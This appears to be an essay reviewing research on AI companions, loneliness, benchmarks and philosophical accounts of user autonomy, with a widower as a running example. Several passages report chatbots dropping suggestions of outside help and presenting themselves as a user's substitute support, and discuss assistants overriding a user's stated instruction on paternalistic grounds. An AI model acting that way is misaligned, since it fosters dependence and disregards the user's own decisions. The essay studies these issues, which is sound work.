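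In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part. Those asked to talk to an AI enjoyed the conversations, but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

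This is the best evidence that personal conversation with an AI displaces human contact, especially the data on dinners, which are easier to count than feelings. The effect probably doesn't come from lost time, since a brief daily chat doesn't take up a dinner hour. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may strengthen grievances or keep people dwelling on their troubles, making them less inclined to go out or call somebody.

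That explanation points to a weakness in the design. The control group wasn't asked to reflect on anything, so the harm may come from dwelling on one's problems every day, with or without an AI. The trial was also large enough to detect very small effects, so a statistically significant result doesn't mean the effect is big. In the plan they published beforehand, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. And the participants talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, whereas Daniel does it because he likes it.

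UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller Canadian trial in which researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which served as the control. Metko, who summarises the study, reports that negative mood fell in both the chatbot and texting groups compared with the journal group. She also notes that the student pairs met in person at the start, so they were not quite texting strangers.

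Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Replika wasn't especially habit-forming either. Among those who replied four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using it after the study, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so it would probably have missed one as small as Zhao and colleagues found.

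The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes made people feel significantly less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none. People who talked to the empathetic chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

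This fits the other results better than it first appears. De Freitas has said the relief doesn't carry over to the next day, while the French and Canadian trials looked for lasting changes. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the Canadian study, told 404 Media that people do feel better if you ask them right after they talk to an AI.

### Correlation and cause

Much of what people read about AI companions comes from surveys of existing users, which are harder to interpret. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. People who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons (standardised coefficient −0.48). But more intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing (+0.27).

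The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show cause and effect. Using companion chatbots may make people unhappy, or people may turn to them because they are already unhappy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots for company.

The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and some of the publicity for it is less careful. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect that a single survey can't establish. Stanford University (2026) also reports that intense use by people with small social networks was associated with poor wellbeing. That is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' figures for overall use, in which the link between heavy use and higher wellbeing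 was if anything stronger for people with few close ties. Using chatbots for companionship, however, was associated with lower wellbeing whatever the size of a person's network.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for a year. When people started using chatbots more for company, they later tended to report more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

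Knowing which came first doesn't show that it caused the other, because something else may have led to both. For example, a man whose wife dies may start talking to a chatbot in the first month but not fully feel her absence until the sixth. Folk made a similar point in comments to 404 Media, cautioning against calling the result a "spiral", though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop. He and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory.

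In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or voice, with different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness or on contact with other people. But Guingrich and Graziano, who review the trial, note that people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were slightly lonelier and socialised slightly less. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonelier or less social, but the trial can't rule that out, because everyone in it used one.

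The experiments make it likely that AI use displaces some human contact, but the measured effects are averages, and they are small or of unclear size. Few of the studies are about people like Daniel. Only 7% of the Character.AI sample was over 50, and the Canadian sample consisted of new students. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but that result means little without a comparison group of similar people who had no chatbot.

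### Do people underestimate how much they would enjoy company?

Daniel is presumably reluctant to see people partly because he expects not to enjoy it. If people generally underestimate how much they will enjoy seeing others, his reluctance is weaker evidence that he would have a bad time.

The best-known test of whether people misjudge how much they will enjoy talking to strangers is *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder. They asked some Chicago train commuters to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone, and some to travel as they normally would. The ones who talked reported the most pleasant journeys and said they had got no less done. Other commuters, asked to imagine the same journeys, expected to enjoy sitting alone the most. Bus passengers made the same mistake. One reason was that people underestimated how willing others were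 to talk.

Schroeder, Lyons and Epley later ran a similar experiment on trains around London, which have a reputation for silence. In *Hello, Stranger?* (2022), they report that people who talked to a stranger had better journeys, as in the earlier experiment, and that much of the worry about talking was about starting a conversation.

Studies of strangers talking on trains are a poor guide to how people feel about contacting someone they already know, such as a sister. *It's Surprisingly Nice to Hear You* (2021) is a closer comparison. Kumar and Epley asked people to get back in touch with an old friend by phone or email. People expected a phone call to be more awkward, but those assigned to phone felt no more awkward than those assigned to email, and they felt closer to their friend afterwards.

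These findings are limited evidence on whether AI systems should encourage people to connect with others. The commuters had agreed to take part, chose whom to sit beside and could get off at their stop. They had a better journey, but nobody showed that the experience made them less lonely a month later.

The benefit also varies between people. In *Costs and Benefits of Acting Extraverted* (2019), Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie asked people to act more extraverted for a week. On average, participants felt better, but the more introverted ones gained less and felt more tired and less like themselves. An assistant designed to assume that everyone underestimates the benefits of company would be wrong about some users, probably including many who had asked it to stop encouraging them to socialize.

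Above all, people in these experiments had little information. A commuter knows nothing about the stranger in the next seat, so it isn't surprising that he guesses badly. But Daniel has known his sister all his life, and if he expects lunch with her to be tiresome, he may be relying on sixty years of experience. The research gives more reason to doubt his predictions about a new walking group, or about how awkward it would be to phone someone he hasn't spoken to since the funeral.

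### Does encouragement from an AI work?

Even if Daniel would enjoy seeing his sister and the assistant is keeping him from it, encouragement helps only if he acts on it. No published randomised trial appears to have compared an assistant that encourages human contact with one that doesn't and measured how much contact users then had with other people. Nor does anyone seem to have measured how often users feel rejected when a chatbot suggests they talk to someone else, or what they do next. They might ring a friend, give up on talking to anyone, or move to a companion app that never suggests it.

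The closest evidence comes from studies that addressed other questions. In the Replika trial, people who chatted with the companion reported a greater desire to connect than people who played word games after one week and after two, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano read this as a wish to connect with other people. But the questions were about whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and a person who says yes might just be having a hard week. The greater desire to connect also didn't lead to any significant difference in their relationships.

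Research that didn't involve AI suggests that people often fail to make contact even when they want to. In *People Are Surprisingly Hesitant to Reach Out to Old Friends* (2024), Aknin and Sandstrom gave people time to write to an old friend they had lost touch with. All of them wanted to, had the friend's contact details and thought the friend would appreciate it, but fewer than a third sent the message. In a final experiment, spending a few minutes messaging current friends first raised the number of people who contacted an old friend by about two-thirds.

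If this carries over to chatbots, telling Daniel that his sister would love to hear from him may do very little, particularly if he already knows it. Helping him write something easy first might do more. The Canadian student trial is consistent with this. Its researchers gave each student a partner and a small daily task, without trying to persuade anyone that people are good company. According to Metko, after the two weeks, the students with human partners were more than twice as likely to keep chatting as those with the AI. An assistant could find someone a partner too, but only if another person is willing.

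Nobody knows whether it helps to keep encouraging someone to seek help from other people after they have said no. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user mentions suicidal thoughts and then declines a suggestion to get help. The chatbots responded almost identically at first, but differed widely after the refusal. Those that stopped suggesting outside help soonest tended to present themselves as the user's source of support instead. Newer versions persisted less in suggesting outside help than older ones.

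Nepal and colleagues think chatbots could become more persuasive by learning from the training that teaches ordinary people to steer someone in crisis toward help. They may be right, but they studied what chatbots replied, so their results can't show whether a second or third suggestion gets anyone to accept. Suicidal thoughts also justify far more persistence than a quiet evening at home does. Their finding that a chatbot may drop the subject and then offer itself as the replacement is more relevant to Daniel. An assistant can respect his refusal without offering itself instead.

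### What the developers' tests measure

AI companies and researchers measure encouragement to connect with other people by examining what models write. OpenAI estimates that substandard replies involving emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real use after its October 2025 update. In automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new model scored 97% for compliance, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared 507 replies found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o.

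These are large improvements on OpenAI's standard, which describes what a good reply looks like. In its example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is glad they enjoy the conversations, adds that "you deserve connection with others too", and asks what makes talking to it easier. The reply seems decent, but it gets the same score whether the user then phones a friend, ignores the suggestion, or feels that even the chatbot is trying to get rid of them.

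The standard may not be the right one, either. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, the clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts differ on about one reply in four, a score of 97% mostly shows that the model's replies match OpenAI's view of what is desirable.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.8 million of its current weekly users. The company says such conversations are hard to detect, so the true number could be quite different. Either way, training a model to redirect these users would affect many people, and its developers would not know where those people go afterward.

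Independent researchers Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a broader test in *EUDAIMONIA*, starting with a Social AI Design Code, which sets out principles for how chatbots should behave socially. They wrote the code with input from psychologists, safety staff at AI companies, and lawyers in cases where young people came to harm. Under the code, chatbots should be open about not being human, should protect closeness between people, and shouldn't use tricks to prolong conversations. Each requirement is a default that an informed adult can override, for example by asking for role-play.

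The benchmark turns nine of the code's requirements into checks. Huang and colleagues searched WildChat, a large public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that might lead a chatbot to break a requirement, and rewrote others to make this more likely. This produced 969 messages with 3,147 checks. Each model answers every message, and another AI model judges the answers. When the researchers used judges from two other companies, the models' ranking barely changed.

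Huang and colleagues released the messages, with results for 22 models, in May 2026 and have since tested four newer ones. The best model so far, xAI's Grok 4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks, compared with 19.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nineteen months earlier, Grok 3 had failed 67.3%. To check that companies weren't just training on the public messages, the researchers also kept 229 longer conversations private. The models did worse on these, but Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still came first and second.

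The check closest to measuring whether a model encourages human contact is called "human relationship replacement". A model fails it by presenting itself as a source of comfort, or as a substitute for people, when a user is upset or having trouble in a relationship. Together, the 26 models failed 63% of these checks. The researchers chose messages that at least one older model had already failed on, so chatbots don't necessarily do this in 63% of such conversations.

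Under the full code in *EUDAIMONIA*, chatbots should encourage healthy relationships between people, but the benchmark only checks for replies that present the chatbot as a substitute for those relationships. A model can pass without ever mentioning other people, so the benchmark mainly tests for the mildest form of encouragement, which is not discouraging contact. *INTIMA* (2025), another benchmark of how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship, includes a category for replies that suggest talking to a human. Like *EUDAIMONIA*, it evaluates only the replies, not whether users then contact anyone.

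Huang and colleagues say that they measure behaviour linked to risk, and that measuring harm would mean observing users over time. Their evidence for the link comes from a small number of court cases and from research on what makes people like one another, such as flattery and sharing personal details. It is reasonable to think the same things make people attached to chatbots, but a benchmark can't show whether that attachment displaces human company.

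Grading an assistant's replies doesn't show whether they lead people to contact others. Suppose one assistant tells Daniel that his sister might like to hear from him, and he doesn't call her. Another tells him it will always be there to comfort him, which cheers him up so much that he does. A test that grades only the replies would pass the first assistant and fail the second. The second reply may still be a bad habit to train into a model, but finding out which assistant leads more people to call their sisters requires measuring what users do after the conversation.

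A proper trial wouldn't be difficult to design. A developer could ask for volunteers, assign half of them to an assistant that encourages human contact, and count everyone's calls, visits and shared meals over several months. The developer would need to keep following people who stopped using the assistant, since those who felt pushed away might leave first. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

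## Autonomy: which of a user's preferences should count

Suppose a developer ran that trial and found that encouragement works and that most people were glad of it. That wouldn't change the fact that Daniel told his assistant not to send him out to meet people. *Autonomy* means governing one's own life by one's own values and decisions. Anyone who cares about Daniel's autonomy will want the assistant to respect his preferences, but he has several kinds of preferences, and they can conflict.

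### Five kinds of preference

Suppose that one evening in November, Daniel has been talking to the assistant about cricket for an hour and wants to continue. This is a *momentary want*, and it's easy to detect because he keeps typing.

His *stated instruction* is that the assistant shouldn't encourage him to go out and meet people. Suppose he gave this instruction in March, after the assistant had suggested a lunch club three times in a week, and hasn't mentioned the instruction since.

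His behaviour also shows *habits*. He opens the app at about eight most evenings, and he rings his sister every Sunday. A developer that saw only the app's logs would miss those calls and might conclude that he prefers the assistant to people.

He may have *wants about his own wants*. Perhaps he doesn't want to see anyone but wishes he wanted to, as he did when his wife was alive.

Finally, there is what he would prefer *on reflection*, after calmly considering the relevant facts. He might decide that he'd like his sister to visit once a fortnight and that he never wants to hear about the lunch club again.

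If the assistant acted on what he wants at the moment, it would keep talking about cricket. If it acted on his wish to be more sociable, it might help him plan an outing, which his instruction seems to forbid. If it acted on his reflective preference, it would suggest his sister but not the club. A developer that promises to respect users' preferences hasn't said which of these preferences its assistant will act on.

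What people want in the moment is a poor guide, because they can enjoy a conversation that does them no good. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could weaken a user's ability to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements or act on their own values. Users at first rated these conversations positively. In one example, someone asks Claude for help with a troubled relationship. If Claude dictates that they should put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace what they actually care about.

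Severe cases were rare, with about 1 conversation in 2,100 having the potential to seriously distort a user's value judgements. The researchers measured this potential rather than actual harm. The rates were highest, though, in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, which include most of what Daniel might discuss in the evening. A developer that trained its model only on users' ratings would reward some of these conversations.

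A user's habits can also be misleading about what they want. Olson's *You're in relationship with AI* describes a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for more than 18 months. When an interviewer, Amelia Miller, asked why she didn't stop, the woman said that she had come too far and couldn't "delete him". Her usage would have looked like devotion, but she sounds more like someone who feels stuck.

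Daniel's instruction also has weaknesses, since it is eight months old and he gave it because he was annoyed about a lunch club. But he told the assistant what to do, whereas it has to work out what he wants from the other four. His instruction is therefore a decision about his own life as well as evidence of what he wants. An assistant that weighs it as one clue among several overlooks that decision.

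### Wanting to want something

Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference a person's own. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and feels defeated by it whenever he gives in, while the other is glad to have it. Only the first acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on.

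Gerald Dworkin developed a related view in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), where he describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. Philosophers call such accounts *hierarchical* because they give a person's judgements about their desires authority over the desires themselves.

On a hierarchical account, whether Daniel's reluctance to see people is autonomous depends on whether he endorses it. If he has thought about it and is content to be someone who stays in, his refusal is fully his own. If he wishes he felt like going out, his reluctance resembles an unwilling addict's craving, and helping him overcome it could serve his autonomy.

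Even if Daniel regrets his reluctance to socialize, that alone doesn't permit the assistant to ignore his instruction, because he may still endorse it. He may wish he were more sociable but not want software to remind him of it, just as a man can want to lose weight and still forbid his wife to comment on what he eats.

Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that desires about desires are only more desires, and it's unclear why they should have special authority. Perhaps Daniel wishes he were sociable only because he has read in every leaflet since the funeral that widowers should keep busy. In that case, his wish to want company may be less his own than his liking for a quiet house. Frankfurt's test depends only on how Daniel's desires are arranged now, so it can't distinguish a wish he arrived at himself from one he picked up from leaflets.

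### How the preference arose

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) addresses this problem with a *historical* account. On his view, a desire is a person's own if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on that process without deceiving themselves, and nothing may be inhibiting their reflection. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after considering how they came to have it.

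Daniel's refusal could have come about in very different ways. Perhaps the house was full of visitors during his wife's illness, and he found afterwards that he liked the quiet. Looking back on that probably wouldn't trouble him. Or perhaps, for a year, whenever he mentioned going out, the assistant remarked on how tiring people can be and said how much it looked forward to their evenings. If he read those conversations in order, he might be appalled. On Christman's account, the refusal would be Daniel's own in the first case but perhaps not in the second, even if he gave the instruction in the same words.

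This makes the developer's conduct relevant. If its product has weakened a man's desire to be with other people, the developer can't defend the result as his free choice. It is well placed to find out whether this happened to Daniel, because the assistant's side of the conversation is the part of his history it knows best. It knows far less about the sixty-odd years before he installed the app, so it should hesitate to say that his preferences in general have a bad history.

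Most ordinary preferences pass Christman's test, even though people get their tastes from parents, schoolfriends and advertisements. The test requires only that Daniel wouldn't reject the influences on him, not that he chose them, so his dislike of lunch clubs passes even if he picked it up from his father.

### Self-government with other people's help

*Relational autonomy* is the view that people build and sustain the capacity for self-government through their relationships with others. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) contains several versions of it. A modest version makes the causal claim that people learn to make up their own minds by growing up among others who listen to them and argue with them. Some contributors go further and hold that self-government partly consists in attitudes such as self-trust or a sense of one's own worth, which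 other people's treatment can strengthen or destroy.

If Daniel talks only to an assistant that goes along with his plans, he may get out of practice at defending them, and nobody will tell him when he has started to believe something silly. Seeing his sister might make him better at running his own life. A developer could therefore encourage human contact for the sake of autonomy, whether or not company makes Daniel happier.

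But the relational view also counts against pressing him. If the assistant met every refusal with a kind explanation of why he didn't really mean it, it could wear down the self-trust that, on this view, he needs. The view doesn't favour every kind of contact either. The feminist philosophers who developed it had oppressive families and communities in mind as well as supportive ones. A sister who sneers at his every decision could damage his autonomy more than a year of evenings alone.

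The stronger versions also risk insulting a competent man again, by implying that he doesn't count as self-governing because of how other people have treated him. The causal version avoids this, because a developer who accepts it can say that Daniel is entitled to decide now and that he may decide better with good company around him.

None of the three accounts allows the assistant simply to disregard Daniel's instruction. They differ on what would justify raising it with him again: a sign that he regrets his reluctance, evidence that something distorted it, or a loss of confidence in his own judgement.

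### Adaptive preferences

Daniel might also have stopped wanting company because he couldn't get it. Suppose he rang three old friends after the funeral, none of them rang back, and by spring he was telling himself that he had never much liked them. A preference that a person forms by adjusting to poor options is called an *adaptive preference*. Jon Elster discusses the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

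Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is available. The fox changes his mind without noticing, by belittling what he can't have. Someone who decides to learn to enjoy a quiet house is much closer to governing himself. The two may look the same from outside, but Elster suggests that an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the missing option becomes available. If one of the friends finally rang, Daniel might be delighted if he had only soured on them, but he might politely keep the call short if he had learned to like the quiet.

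One of Miller's clients had a preference that looks partly adaptive. Olson reports that the client, who came to Miller in her current work as what she calls a human-AI relationship coach, spent his long commute talking to ChatGPT. Miller suggested that he list people he could call instead, but he didn't think they would want to hear from him. When she asked how he would feel if they called him, he admitted that he would feel good. His preference rested on a belief about other people, and her question led him to examine it. But he had come to Miller for this kind of help, whereas Daniel has asked his assistant to leave the subject alone.

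Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which is about poverty and development work, gives a stricter definition. For Khader, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might change after scrutiny and in better conditions. She denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy, because many are making sensible bargains in bad circumstances. She recommends improving their options and discussing the matter with them rather than overruling them.

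A man who has a warm house and books and calls his sister on Sundays would probably not meet that definition, but a man who no longer answers the door might.

The idea is dangerous when developers use it, because it can explain away any refusal. If Daniel says he doesn't want company, the assistant can conclude that he is saying what someone who had given up hope would say. If he replies that he hasn't given up hope, it can answer that people who have often don't realise it. Once the assistant reasons like this, nothing Daniel says can count against the diagnosis, and his instruction no longer affects what the assistant does.

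Developers are also likely to label preferences as adaptive only when people turn down company. A woman who accepts every invitation may have adjusted to a family that never let her be alone, but nobody proposes that her assistant should question her about it. A developer that treats the two cases differently is relying on a view about how people ought to live, and should defend that view openly.

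A developer can guard against both mistakes by having the assistant require specific evidence, such as the three unanswered calls, and offer an option instead of a diagnosis. If the assistant handles Daniel's email and a friend writes to him, it should tell him, as it would about any other message. If he reads the message and still prefers his evening in, the sour-grapes explanation becomes less plausible, and the assistant should be more willing to take him at his word.

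### Would he agree if he thought about it?

*Reflective endorsement* is the approval a person would give to a desire or habit after informed and unhurried thought. It is an attractive test because it seems to respect both Daniel's judgement and his longer-term interests. The assistant would only have to work out what Daniel would approve of after such thought. It wouldn't have to obey his every whim, and the developer wouldn't have to decide how widowers should live.

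That depends on how far the imagined reflection goes. Peter Railton argued in "Moral Realism" (1986) that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed. Connie Rosati objected in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that acquiring so much information might change someone so much that the original person would have no reason to defer to the changed one. A modest standard is safer. It is reasonable to ask what Daniel would say after a good night's sleep, having learned that his sister misses him, but no one knows what he would say if he had experienced every possible old age.

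Daniel might also think hard about his refusal and become firmer in it. People who propose the test often seem to assume that reflection would convince an isolated user that he was wrong.

In practice, a model would make this prediction mainly from what Daniel types, and the company that trained it would have an interest in the answer. A company that profits from long conversations has a reason to predict that he would endorse two hours a night, or, if it is worried about lawsuits, that he would rather be with his family.

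The simplest check is to ask him, at a calm moment, whether he still wants the rule he set in March. But he has asked the assistant to drop the subject, so even the question is a small breach, and asking every week would defeat the purpose. It would be better to ask when he first gives the instruction whether he also wants the assistant to avoid mentioning his sister.

A developer could instead check whether users approve afterwards, but approval that the intervention itself produced is weak evidence that they would have approved beforehand. If the assistant talked Daniel into joining a choir and he came to love it, he would presumably be glad. But people often come to like what they have ended up with, and he might have been just as glad if it had talked him into buying a telescope. The maker of a companion chatbot could also cite users' later approval to defend making them dependent on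 it, since many of them would say they were grateful.

Even an accurate forecast of consent isn't consent. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would agree to an operation must still ask him. Asking lets the patient decide what may happen to his body, while acting on a forecast leaves that decision with the surgeon. Doctors rely on forecasts for unconscious patients because they can't ask them, but Daniel is awake and has already answered.

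People often act on guesses about what others want. Most people don't mind if a friend brings them a cup of tea without asking, because the tea is trivial and they can leave it. Similarly, the assistant could reasonably guess that Daniel would like to hear the cricket score, but it shouldn't accept a lunch invitation on his behalf just because it expects he'd thank it later.

Scale makes mistakes more serious. Suppose a developer predicted that a million users who had refused encouragement would be glad of it on reflection, and was right about 90% of them. If its assistant acted on these predictions, it would be pressing 100,000 people who had refused and meant it. Whether a company should act on such predictions at all is a separate question about paternalism.

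### Reliance in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has adopted a version of the reflective test in *Claude's Constitution*, which accepts the forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic says that Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

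This is a mild form of outward encouragement. Claude doesn't have to withhold comfort or send the user elsewhere, and it could follow the guidance by responding warmly when Daniel mentions that his sister rang.

The code example is easy because hardly anyone regrets not learning to write one script. The exceptions are harder. Anthropic makes one for people who have said they want to get better at something themselves, which respects a stated want. It makes another where Claude can reasonably infer that "engagement or dependence isn't in their interest". But Daniel's interests can differ from what he would endorse. He might fully understand that two hours a night isn't good for him and endorse it anyway, as people endorse smoking a pipe.

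One way to reconcile the two is to treat Daniel's interests as evidence of what he would endorse, because most people, on reflection, want what is good for them. This works for most users, but not for someone who knowingly chooses against their own interests.

Other parts of the constitution favour taking Daniel at his word. Anthropic distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals, and also asks Claude to consider their long-term wellbeing and their autonomy, which includes the right to make decisions about matters within their own life. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. How Daniel spends his evenings is surely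 his own affair, so the natural reading is that Claude may express a concern and should then do as he asks.

Anthropic doesn't make this a rule. It generally prefers to cultivate judgement because rules don't anticipate every situation, though it acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also says that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question. A wise model could use this freedom to recognise that Daniel's instruction was really about the lunch club. But Daniel can't tell from the constitution exactly how Claude will balance his autonomy against his wellbeing next Tuesday.

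Anthropic worries about training a model to always recommend professional help because, on its current understanding, teaching even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. The same reasoning counts against training Claude to mention friends and family whenever someone sounds sad. Daniel would soon recognise the suggestion as a formula, and the model might learn that caring for upset people means getting rid of them.

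The constitution also limits Daniel's say by letting businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it does. Anthropic says Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, even if a user asks to. If Daniel used a product with that instruction, he could lose the comforting conversation as well as the suggestions about his sister, whatever he would endorse on reflection.

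### Prediction and decision in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on explicit levels of authority, and these partly determine which kinds of preference count. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that cues from context can change low-level defaults such as tone. Defaults that users need to be able to trust, such as truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction. Users can't change the hard rules at all. So Daniel's habits could make the assistant chattier, but he would have to ask outright before it stopped being objective.

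The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a hard rule on human relationships, headed "Respect real-world ties". The rule asked the assistant to support the user's wider connections and prohibited any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire" for meaningful human contact. The rule is unusual because it protects a desire. The assistant may not make Daniel stop wanting to see people, even if he would then be perfectly satisfied with the assistant. Christman's account of autonomy supports a rule like this, because on that account whether a preference counts depends partly on how it was formed, and the product would have worn down Daniel's wish for company.

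The rule's high status is surprising, because OpenAI says in the same document that it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. A user can't override the rule, but the document's examples suggest that it doesn't cancel Daniel's instruction. When a user has romantic feelings for the assistant, the approved reply says that this is all right as long as the feelings don't affect their real-life relationships or make them withdraw from what matters. When another user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the assistant is supposed to help them think and leave the decision to them. An assistant could follow the rule without ever telling Daniel to go out, provided it didn't try to replace his sister.

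On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this text with one built around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The evidence that the rule on real-world ties survived is indirect. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises OpenAI's list of changes, which includes new principles on agency and the removal of most style guidance, but mentions no change to this rule. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the system of authority levels fundamentally unchanged. He also found that OpenAI had removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and he thinks these sections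 were more than matters of style. The rule probably still stands, though a summary of changes could miss a rewording.

The new text addresses reflective endorsement. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret before they send it, but it must not treat a prediction of what they would choose "as a decision the user has already made".

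OpenAI distinguishes more sharply than Anthropic between a prediction about the user and the user's consent. Anthropic uses what a person would endorse as the standard for acceptable reliance. OpenAI lets the model use a prediction as a reason to start a conversation, but the user still has to decide. In Daniel's case, if the assistant believed he'd be glad to see more of his sister, it could say something to help him consider it, but it couldn't act as if he had agreed.

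But the email is a much easier case than Daniel's. The assistant has an obvious moment to speak up, just before the user presses send, and waiting until morning does little harm. No one evening is clearly the right time to help Daniel reflect, and an assistant that tried every night would be nagging him. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do when a case is difficult.

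According to Infobae, when the model helps someone compare job offers, it can use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Similarly, if Daniel asked for birthday ideas, the assistant could suggest things to do at home and add that it had left out parties because of what he said in March. He could then correct it in a few words, without having to defend his social life.

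OpenAI says its models don't yet fully meet these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, so Daniel's assistant might still bring up the lunch club.

### Instructions that bind a later self

Some users want an assistant to hold them to a decision. Suppose Daniel tells it to stop chatting at seven on Sundays so that he will ring his sister, and not to let him talk it out of this. On Sunday at seven, he is enjoying himself and asks it to keep chatting.

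Under OpenAI's rule for the user who didn't want to order sweets on impulse, the assistant would check once with Daniel and carry on if he confirmed, because his later instruction replaces the earlier one.

Mowshowitz accepts that this is a valid option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly. His phrase is "tie yourself to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He argues that users should at least be able to set a rule that makes it considerably harder to change their minds later.

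Dworkin used the same story in his account of autonomy. The ropes restrict Odysseus' freedom for an hour, but he chose them because he didn't want to act on a desire he knew he would have. The sailors respect his autonomy by ignoring his pleas. If Daniel's Sunday rule expresses what he cares about, and his wish to carry on is only a passing mood, then an assistant that gives in after one question fails to respect his autonomy.

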